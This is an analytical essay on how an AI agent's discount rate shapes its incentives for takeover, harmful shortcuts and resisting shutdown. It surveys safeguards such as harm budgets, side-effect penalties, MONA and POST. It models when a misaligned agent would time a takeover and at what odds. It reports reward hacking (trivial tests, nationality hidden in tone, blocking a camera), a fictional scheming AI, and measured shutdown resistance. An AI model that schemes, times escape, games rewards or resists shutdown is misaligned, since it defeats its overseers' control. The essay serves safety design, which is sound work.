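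For an AI with good goals, the first reductions in patience only cause harm. An AI with bad goals is already dangerous when it is patient, so the designer has to weigh the new damage caused by impatience against a weaker motive for takeover.

The two hazards can overlap, as in a hypothetical case where an agent runs a factory that will make one unit an hour forever if used carefully. The agent could instead stop production for an hour to remove the safety limits, then make two units an hour for 30 days, after which the factory would be scrap. It could also start a takeover that needs a week and is worth 10³⁰ times the ordinary work it displaces.

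| Half-life | Scraps the factory | Starts the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No | Yes |
| 10 days | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6 hours (the 35%-an-hour agent) | Yes | No |
| 30 minutes | No | No |

The agent scraps the factory at any half-life between one hour and about 30 days, and it favours the takeover at any half-life above 1.7 hours. Cutting the half-life from a year to ten days therefore adds the risk that the agent scraps the factory without removing the risk of a takeover. At 30 minutes the agent does neither, because doubling its output would not make up for even an hour's lost production.

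A more capable agent is dangerous at shorter half-lives than a less capable one. If taking over needed only a day, the agents in the bottom two rows would both try. If removing the safety limits took one minute, any agent with a half-life of about a minute or more would scrap the factory.

### When an agent makes its attempt

In Saklakov's model a takeover always succeeds, so an agent that wants to attempt one has no reason to wait. A real agent might expect its chances to improve as it gains skills, access and trust. The following model is an illustration, not a published result. An attempt after $t$ months succeeds with probability $1-e^{-t/s}$, where a larger $s$ means that the chance grows more slowly. Success is worth $V$, failure is worth nothing, and the agent discounts continuously at a rate of $r$ a month. Planning an attempt for month $t$ is then worth

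$$V\,(1-e^{-t/s})\,e^{-rt}$$

now. Waiting raises the chance of success but reduces the weight of the prize. The two effects balance when the chance reaches

$$\frac{1}{1+rs}$$

and the agent acts at that point. With $s$ = 12 months:

| Discount rate per month | Half-life | Time of attempt | Chance of success | Average failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 months | 27 months | 89% | 0.12 |
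| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 7.3 months | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 21 days | 1 month | 8% | 12 |

More impatient agents make their attempts earlier and are less likely to succeed. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour would try after about two hours and 20 minutes, with about a 1 in 3,800 chance of success.

Because these agents have nothing to lose, they are more aggressive than most real ones would be. *Scheming AIs* points out that a high chance of failure makes an escape or takeover less attractive, especially to an AI with other goals that the attempt would put at risk. The model also assumes that the agent times its attempt well. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum essay about the same decision, expected some of the weakest AIs capable of a takeover to try too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would be quite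 rational.

### Paying an agent not to try

Now suppose the agent receives a steady payment for as long as it makes no attempt, and that the prize arrives $d$ months after a successful takeover, because the agent also needs time to use its power. Even an attempt that is certain to succeed is then worth only $Ve^{-rd}$. A payment of $w$ a month forever is worth $w/r$, so the agent never tries if

$$w \ge rVe^{-rd}$$

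A small monthly payment is enough to satisfy a very patient agent, because it values all the payments still to come, or a very impatient one, because it hardly values the delayed prize. The required payment is largest in between, when the discount rate $r$ equals $1/d$, where $d$ is the delay before the prize. With a delay of six months, the payment has to be 0.9% of the prize's value $V$ at a monthly discount rate of 0.01, 6.1% at 1/6 (a half-life of about four months), and 0.2% at 1.

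This peak exists because the prize arrives all at once. If a takeover instead brought a permanent income of $v$ a month, the payment would have to be $ve^{-rd}$, which falls steadily as the agent becomes less patient. An agent with medium patience therefore requires the largest payment if it wants a stock of things, such as everything it could make from the Earth, but not if it wants control of a permanent income.

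Paying too little can make matters worse. If the payment is a fraction $f$ of the amount needed, the agent waits until its chance of success reaches

$$\frac{1+f\,rs}{1+rs}$$

Without any payment, the agent with a discount rate of 1 per month makes its attempt after a month, with an 8% chance of success. With half the necessary payment, it waits more than nine months and then has a 54% chance. The partial payment therefore delays the attempt by about eight months but makes it much more dangerous.

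Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a more general comparison, in which an AI weighs the value of cooperation against the values of successful and failed aggression. If these are $K$, $S$ and $F$, and success is worth more than failure, an AI that maximises expected value attacks only when its chance of success is above

$$\frac{K-F}{S-F}$$

Shulman argues that AIs that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, are less threatening than an analysis of very powerful AIs would suggest. They are less likely to win, which also makes cooperation more attractive to them.

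Discounting changes each of the three values according to when it arrives. Suppose the 35%-an-hour agent earns one unit an hour by cooperating, so $K$ is 2.86, and failure is worth nothing. If a takeover brings 10³⁰ units after five days, the agent will attack even if its chance of winning is only 1 in 12 million. If they arrive after seven days, it won't attack even if it is certain to win.

Shulman's suggestions would make the outcome less sensitive to how long a takeover takes. He suggests building AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. If nothing a takeover could bring is worth more than 1.1 times the value of cooperation, the agent needs a 91% chance of success to prefer a takeover, even an immediate one. For the 35%-an-hour agent, a delay of 13 minutes then removes the motive. Shulman also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI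 gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

A deal with an impatient agent has to pay it quickly. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs for helping with safety, for example by revealing their aims or reporting security holes. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, which the post says would suit AIs without high discount rates. To be worth as much to the agent as an immediate payment, a payment due in a year has to be 1.13 times as large at a discount rate of 0.01 a month, and 163,000 times as large at a rate of 1 a month. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, because humans may struggle to make long-term promises believable. Such deals would also suit an impatient agent.

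### Why expected replacement makes a patient agent hurry

An agent that barely discounts the future may still have little time. Redwood Research expects early misaligned AIs to foresee that more capable successors will make them obsolete. *Can the AI afford to wait* adds that further training might change the AI's goals, and that developers might abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as a rival's better model or the firing of the company's chief executive. The essay's guess is that training is the larger risk, though abandonment is harder for the AI to prevent.

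If the agent faces replacement at random, at an average rate of $h$ a month, it times its attempt as if its discount rate were $r+h$. A constant risk of shutdown has the same effect. An agent with a discount rate of 0.01 a month that expects replacement after six months on average makes its attempt after 4.6 months, with a 32% chance of success. Without the risk of replacement, it would wait 27 months and have an 89% chance.

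A successful takeover would remove the risk of replacement, so the agent values a prize that arrives six months later at 94% of its value. To prevent an attempt, the payment must therefore be $(r+h)Ve^{-rd}$, or 16.6% of $V$ a month. If the same combined rate came from impatience alone, a payment of 6.1% would be enough.

If the patient agent instead knows that its developers will retire it in exactly six months, it waits until the last moment, when its chance of success is 39%. Supervisors should therefore watch a model most closely just before a scheduled retirement, or avoid telling it the date.

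Replacement matters less to an agent whose successors share its goals. If each successor would preserve 90% of what the agent values, replacement adds a tenth of $h$ to the discount rate, and the agent waits 17 months for a 76% chance. Redwood Research suggests changing major parts of the training between generations, so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. *Scheming AIs* describes one advantage of this, which is that a model with no interest in its successor's escape has no reason to plant backdoors for it. But changing the training also removes a reason to wait, and in the example it could bring the attempt forward from 17 months to under five.

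Some agents may not face this pressure. *Can the AI afford to wait* allows that an AI could let its goals change and still get some of what it wants if it can bind its later self or bargain with it. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would have fixed goals and worry about losing them.

Saklakov also models the standoff as a game in which each side knows the other's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, the humans do best to shut it down first. The AI expects this, and the higher risk of shutdown gives it a stronger reason to attack.

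### What a failed attempt is worth as a warning

Redwood Research's post includes a fictional story about an AI called CoCo-Q. In March 2028 it wants power but knows it has no reasonable chance of getting it. It finds several security holes in its data centre and leaves them alone, because exploiting them wouldn't gain it enough to justify the risk of getting caught. There has been no major incident, so the company's leaders and governments see no reason to slow down. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

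A less patient CoCo-Q might have attempted a takeover, failed and alerted everyone. In the timing model, an AI would make an attempt with a 1% chance of success only if its half-life were about two and a half days or it were due to be replaced about that soon.

The warning from a failed attempt is useless if nobody acts on it. Suppose that after each failure the developers start a similar agent from scratch. An attempt after $t$ months fails with probability $e^{-t/s}$, and the probabilities for successive attempts multiply. If the latest attempt comes $T$ months after the start, the chance that no attempt has succeeded is $e^{-T/s}$ at any discount rate. After 27 months, a single attempt by a patient agent and 28 monthly attempts by impatient ones give the same 89% chance of a takeover, so the only effect of impatience is to add failed attacks.

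Now suppose that each failure has a probability $q$ of leading people to prevent all further attempts. The chance that a takeover eventually happens is then

$$\frac{1}{1+q\,rs}$$

| Discount rate per month | No effective response | 10% of failures lead to one | 50% of failures lead to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 89% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 45% | 14% |

Failed attempts also do damage. If a failure costs $A$ and a takeover costs $B$, the expected total is

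$$\frac{B + rs\,A}{1+q\,rs}$$

The expected damage falls as the agent becomes less patient if $A$, the harm done by a failed attempt, is smaller than $qB$, where $q$ is the fraction of failures that lead to an effective response and $B$ is the harm done by a takeover. It rises if $A$ is larger. If half of all failures lead to an effective response, impatience reduces the expected damage when a failed attempt does less than half as much harm as a takeover. If only one failure in a thousand does, a failed attempt must do less than a thousandth as much harm for impatience to reduce the expected damage. If a takeover would kill most people, a thousandth of that harm could still be millions of deaths.

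This calculation makes the impatient agent look safer, relative to the patient one, than it is. It ignores the shortcuts an impatient agent takes in its ordinary work between attempts. It also assumes that people learn nothing about the patient agent during the 27 months it spends waiting, although they might discover its aims by other means or replace it.

A test can produce a warning with much less harm than a real attack. In aphyer's proposal, the bait is a chance to steal enough for 10 extra paperclips, and a failed attempt to take it would do almost no harm. Even a clear warning may be unlikely to lead to an effective response, however, because people have to recognise the attempt for what it is and developers then have to fix the cause. If they only train the agent not to repeat the method they caught, they may produce the narrow dislike that Thornley warns about, and the next attempt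 will use a method they haven't seen.

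## Adding other limits to a discounted agent

Discounting can't give an agent a reason to avoid harm that its reward leaves out, and a half-life short enough to deter a takeover can make shortcuts more attractive. A designer can instead choose a half-life that suits the work and add a separate limit for each remaining failure. Some limits work well with an impatient agent, but others depend on rewards that arrive too late to influence it.

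### Utility that levels off

*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* combines steep discounting with a utility function that gives 1 unit for the first paperclip, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third, and so on. The total never reaches 2, however many paperclips the agent makes. Ten paperclips now are worth 1.998. The whole universe, turned into paperclips one minute from now, is worth

$$2 \times 0.65^{1/60} = 1.986$$

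so the 35%-an-hour agent takes the ten.

Without the levelling off, the agent chooses ten paperclips now over a takeover only if the takeover would take almost six days. With it, a delay of about eight seconds is enough, so the designer no longer has to estimate accurately how long a takeover would take. But the size of the immediate reward matters more. If the agent can have only one paperclip now, it prefers the paperclip only if the takeover would take longer than a half-life. The ceiling also limits the value of huge but improbable prizes.

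Near the ceiling, the agent has little reason to make more paperclips, because an eleventh is worth only 0.001. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its counter failed and recorded nothing, correcting the possible error is worth 0.02, or twenty times as much. The agent might therefore spend its time checking and guarding the count.

Restarting the paperclip count every hour would keep the agent working. Making ten paperclips an hour forever is worth 5.708 to an agent that discounts at 35% an hour, and no takeover could raise that above 5.714. But the agent would then have more reason to avoid shutdown. If it faces a 35% chance of shutdown every hour, removing that risk raises the value of its future from 3.46 to 5.71. With a single lifetime count, an agent that had already made its ten paperclips would have only 0.002 left to gain by surviving.

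Short cuts remain just as attractive when utility levels off, because the quick and safe methods earn the same prize and its utility cancels out of the comparison. The same happens in gambles on delivery dates. All these figures come from calculations, not experiments. The closest experiments concern money, where researchers have tried to train a similar levelling off in utility.

### Risk aversion in resources

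*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example gives an AI with wealth of $w$ dollars a utility of

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate if

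$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which requires about $394. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need about 98% of the universe. The risk-averse AI would also turn down an outsider who offered it the whole universe, if it thought the outsider had only a 50% chance of paying.

The proposal tolerates large errors in training. Even if the AI's risk aversion is 10,000 times weaker than intended, with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, a payment of about $3.94 million is enough to deter a takeover attempt. But this works only if the AI thinks the payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so an AI that is nearly certain of winning will still attack.

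Steep discounting makes the payments much more expensive. For an agent that discounts at 10% a year, $394 now is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. The agent that discounts at 35% an hour would need about $138 an hour. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests delaying payment for work that humans can't yet judge, such as research on AI alignment, and calculates that a five-year delay raises the price to $633 for an AI that discounts at 10% a year. For the agent that discounts at 35% an hour, a one-day delay raises the price to about $12 million.

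Late payment can also make theft attractive. If both payoffs were immediate, the AI in the example would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. But if the $394 would arrive more than about seven hours after the $10, an agent that discounts by 35% an hour tries to steal the $10.

This kind of risk aversion barely affects gambles on dates. *Risk-Averse AIs* converts future payments to their present value before applying the utility function, so the risk aversion works like the entropic risk measure described earlier. The AI prefers a certain date to a gamble on dates only while the discounted prize is worth more than $100. A payment of $394 stays above $100 for about 14 years at 10% a year, but falls below it in just over three hours at 35% an hour. The 35%-an-hour agent therefore values an even chance of $394 in one hour or nine about 1.4 times as much as $394 in exactly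 five. It would also choose a 1 in 7,000 chance of $394 now over a certain $394 tomorrow.

Risk aversion can be dangerous in an AI that cares about more than money. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI whose only goal is human welfare might disobey any instruction that slightly raises the risk of a terrible future, or even try to cause human extinction to prevent a worse fate. The paper therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unrestricted welfare maximisation.

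Whether training can produce the right preferences is uncertain, because developers can offer an AI only small gambles and must hope that its caution extends to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Before training, the model chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. Training on low-stakes examples raised this to about 70%, compared with 52% for training on pairs of better and worse answers and 39% for steering the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models but don't consider the results consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. At 70%, a model facing ten independent chances to rebel would decline all of them less than 3% of the time.

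*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also reports that models with 9 to 31 billion parameters were risk-averse outside their training settings. The amount of training text mattered far more than anything else the study varied.

Leading models already show some caution about money. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million, meaning that they would give up that share of a gamble's average value for certainty. The Forethought proposal needs far more caution than this. A model with a 15% premium would need a guaranteed payment of about $4.25 million to give up an even chance of $10 million or nothing, while the AI in Forethought's example would give it up for $69.

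In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was not confident that the training would generalise to extreme stakes if the AI was badly misaligned. A commenter worried instead that the training might produce schemers too cautious to accept any deal.

### A limit on undiscounted harm

Neither kind of levelling off deals with harm that arrives after the agent has its reward. A designer could let the agent discount rewards while limiting the total harm it may cause, whenever that harm arrives. If $h_t$ is the harm at time $t$, the agent would choose the plan that maximises

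$$E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Bigl[\sum_t h_t\Bigr] \le B$$

where $B$ is its harm budget. In the earlier choice between a 24-hour safe path and a one-hour short cut, the short cut caused damage worth 20 prizes after three days. A budget of one prize rules it out at any discount factor. The 35%-an-hour agent then takes the safe path, although it values that path at only 0.00003 of a prize, unless it has something quicker to do.

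The harm budget has to cover the whole job. If the agent revises its plan hourly and gets a new budget of one prize each time, it could cause 24 prizes' worth of harm in a day. A limit on average harm also allows a one in a million chance of harm worth a million prizes, so severe harms need a separate limit on their probability.

The hardest part is defining and predicting harm. The designer has to specify which losses count, what would have happened without the agent, and how far ahead to look. The agent is a poor choice of forecaster because, at a discount rate of 35% an hour, a two-hour investigation reduces the present value of its reward by 58%, and an honest forecast may rule out the action it wants to take. A separate team or model should make the forecast and should gain nothing from approving the action.

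An independent forecaster will still miss some harms, and the agent may find them by searching through many plans. If the forecaster overlooks 1% of harmful shortcuts, an agent that submits 300 of them has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the errors are independent. Impatience helps a little because it discourages long searches.

Direct restrictions on actions avoid some of this forecasting. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the examples of keeping a data-centre controller within safe operating limits and stopping a computer-using agent from fully deleting files. They think such restrictions make sense where people know which actions are dangerous, but are unsuitable for general-purpose AI because it can usually reach the same result in many ways.

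### Penalties for large side effects

A side-effect penalty doesn't require a list of harms. It charges the agent for changing the world more than its task requires, whatever the change is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* develops a version called attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In simplified form, the agent's reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

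$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

Here $Q_i$ measures how well the agent could pursue the $i$th of $N$ other goals afterwards, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking a machine lowers some of the $Q_i$, and seizing a thousand computers raises many of them. The penalty applies in both cases, so it discourages both damage and takeovers.

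The $Q_i$ have a discount factor too. Suppose one of the other goals would bring one unit of reward an hour forever, and an action would make that goal impossible starting 24 hours from now. With a discount factor of 0.65 an hour, the $Q_i$ for that goal falls by only 0.00009, so the penalty is negligible. With a factor of 0.99, it falls by 79. A designer should therefore calculate the penalty with a long half-life, even if the agent discounts its own reward steeply.

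This combination avoids the plan reversals caused by subtracting slowly discounted harm from steeply discounted reward. The agent receives the whole penalty when it acts, so it discounts the penalty and the reward at the same rate when it plans ahead. Because the penalty is immediate, even a very impatient agent takes it seriously. A designer who can forecast a specific harm could penalise the agent for it in the same way.

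Penalties of this kind have worked in small grid-based simulations and in a more complex game based on Conway's Game of Life, where they made agents preserve their options. In real work, a large change may be what the user asked for, and a successful cure for a disease would change more than a failed attempt. The measure can also miss harm to people that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too small, the agent will act despite the penalty, and if it is too large, the agent will do nothing.

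### Letting an overseer do the long-term thinking

A designer can remove the agent's reason to plan ahead altogether, instead of shortening its half-life. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. The overseer considers the long-term consequences, and the agent only has to earn a good rating now.

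Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, developed this into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later. Later rewards don't count, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. The agent can still complete a long project if the overseer recognises each useful step.

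The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through several actions that together do something the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues trained models with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The MONA model earned a lower training score but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
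- **Judging loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
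- **Pushing boxes.** A simple simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

The box experiment also varied how far ahead the agent planned and how accurate the overseer's ratings were. With less accurate ratings, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but even with very noisy ratings there was a planning distance at which it performed well without cheating.

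Planning a little further ahead can make an agent do worse. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 and an agent that considers two earns −91. The two-step agent looks far enough ahead to find an attractive reward but not the loss that follows it.

MONA works only if the overseer judges the plan without seeing its results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers rated each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because hints that worked earned higher ratings. The overseer must therefore predict a plan's consequences, and harm that nobody foresees goes unpunished, as it does with a harm budget.

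The method also can't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the coding task, a model could write code that returned the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step safely shorter than the agent would need to do something unacceptable. For a highly capable system, that step may have to be very short. They also accept that MONA agents will miss good strategies that no overseer understands, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems.

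In 2020, Richard Ngo raised the more basic objection that a model trained this way may still learn to plan internally. Predicting what a far-sighted overseer will approve of may require planning, and the model might then use that ability for its own goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking. MONA removes one incentive to learn long-term cheating, but a model could have acquired long-term goals elsewhere in its training.

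An agent that wants approval also has a reason to manipulate the person who gives it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the novel may persuade the overseer to approve the plan, but without reading it they can't judge its effects well. Reducing the agent's influence on the overseer therefore leaves them with less information for their rating.

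### No preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests a way to keep a patient agent from resisting shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. The agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer if it runs for ten hours either way. But it has no preference between any ten-hour life and any five-hour life, however many paperclips it makes in each, and chooses between them at random.

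Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each lifespan. Suppose an agent earns one unit an hour and humans will shut it down after either one hour or ten. It can give up half a unit to make the ten-hour life more likely. An ordinary patient agent would do so if this raised the chance of the ten-hour life by more than about 6 percentage points. The POST agent refuses, because it would be half a unit worse off whether it ran for one hour or ten.

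Thornley's earlier theorems assumed that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and POST avoids their conclusion by dropping that assumption. An agent with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley proposes training the agent to make a plan and stick to it, like the precommitted agent in the gym example.

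To train such an agent, engineers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. They call this a discounted reward, but the discount applies to repetition, not delay. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents trained this way in grid-based simulations pursued their goals effectively while choosing lifespans at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that these tests measure usefulness separately for each lifespan, so an agent isn't marked down for collecting less in a shorter life than in a longer one.

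*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. According to a summary of the paper on LessWrong, four models were tested in new situations where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the share of answers in which the models did this by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown brought little benefit. These reductions are encouraging, but the method did not eliminate the behaviour.

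POST would let a designer use a long half-life without giving the agent a reason to make sacrifices to survive. But it doesn't stop a paperclip maximiser from seizing factories if that would produce more paperclips in a life of the same length. Humans could still shut the agent down if they noticed in time. If an accident that destroys the agent counts as the end of its life, the agent may also be careless about such accidents, because it ignores their effect on its lifespan. POST also doesn't reduce the risks from delayed harm or gambles on delivery dates.

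### Choosing among the limits

The table assumes that each limit works as intended and shows what it does to the main failures.

| Limit | Takeover | Short cut with delayed harm | Gamble on delivery dates | Resistance to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility that levels off | Little to gain if ordinary work nearly reaches the ceiling | No effect | No effect | Weak only with a lifetime ceiling |
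| Risk aversion in resources | Deters risky attempts if payment is prompt and credible | Little effect | Little effect under steep discounting | Prompt pay can deter risky resistance |
| Undiscounted harm limit | Prevents attempts that the forecaster recognises | Prevents harm that the forecaster recognises | No effect unless lateness counts as harm | No effect unless resistance counts as harm |
| Side-effect penalty | Makes gaining power costly | Helps if the penalty looks far ahead | No effect | Makes some methods costly |
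| MONA | Removes the training incentive for multi-step plans | Helps if the overseer foresees the harm | Helps if the overseer values punctuality | Removes the training incentive for multi-step plans |
| POST | Removes survival as a motive, but not higher output | No effect | No effect | Removes the motive to pay for survival |

None of these limits automatically carries over to a successor, so the agent may start one that has no harm budget or side-effect penalty. The designer should either count a successor's forecast harm against the agent as soon as the agent starts it, or prevent the agent from starting successors.

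A reviewer could proceed in this order:

1. List the actions available to the agent, with the time each takes, the time until any harm appears, and the time its safe alternative needs. Include actions that cost the agent nothing.
2. Calculate the agent's choices at the proposed half-life, and mark each failure that discounting leaves or causes.
3. Change the timing where possible. Pay for safe work sooner, and charge for forecast harm when the agent acts.
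4. Add a limit for each remaining failure, and name the person or system that will supply its forecasts, ratings or payments.
5. Repeat the calculations with all the limits in place, because they can interfere with one another. A payment that deters a patient agent from a takeover may be worthless to an impatient one.
6. Test the trained agent on new jobs, including some where the forecaster or overseer makes a mistake, and count the harm without discounting it. Run the same tests on any successor it can start.
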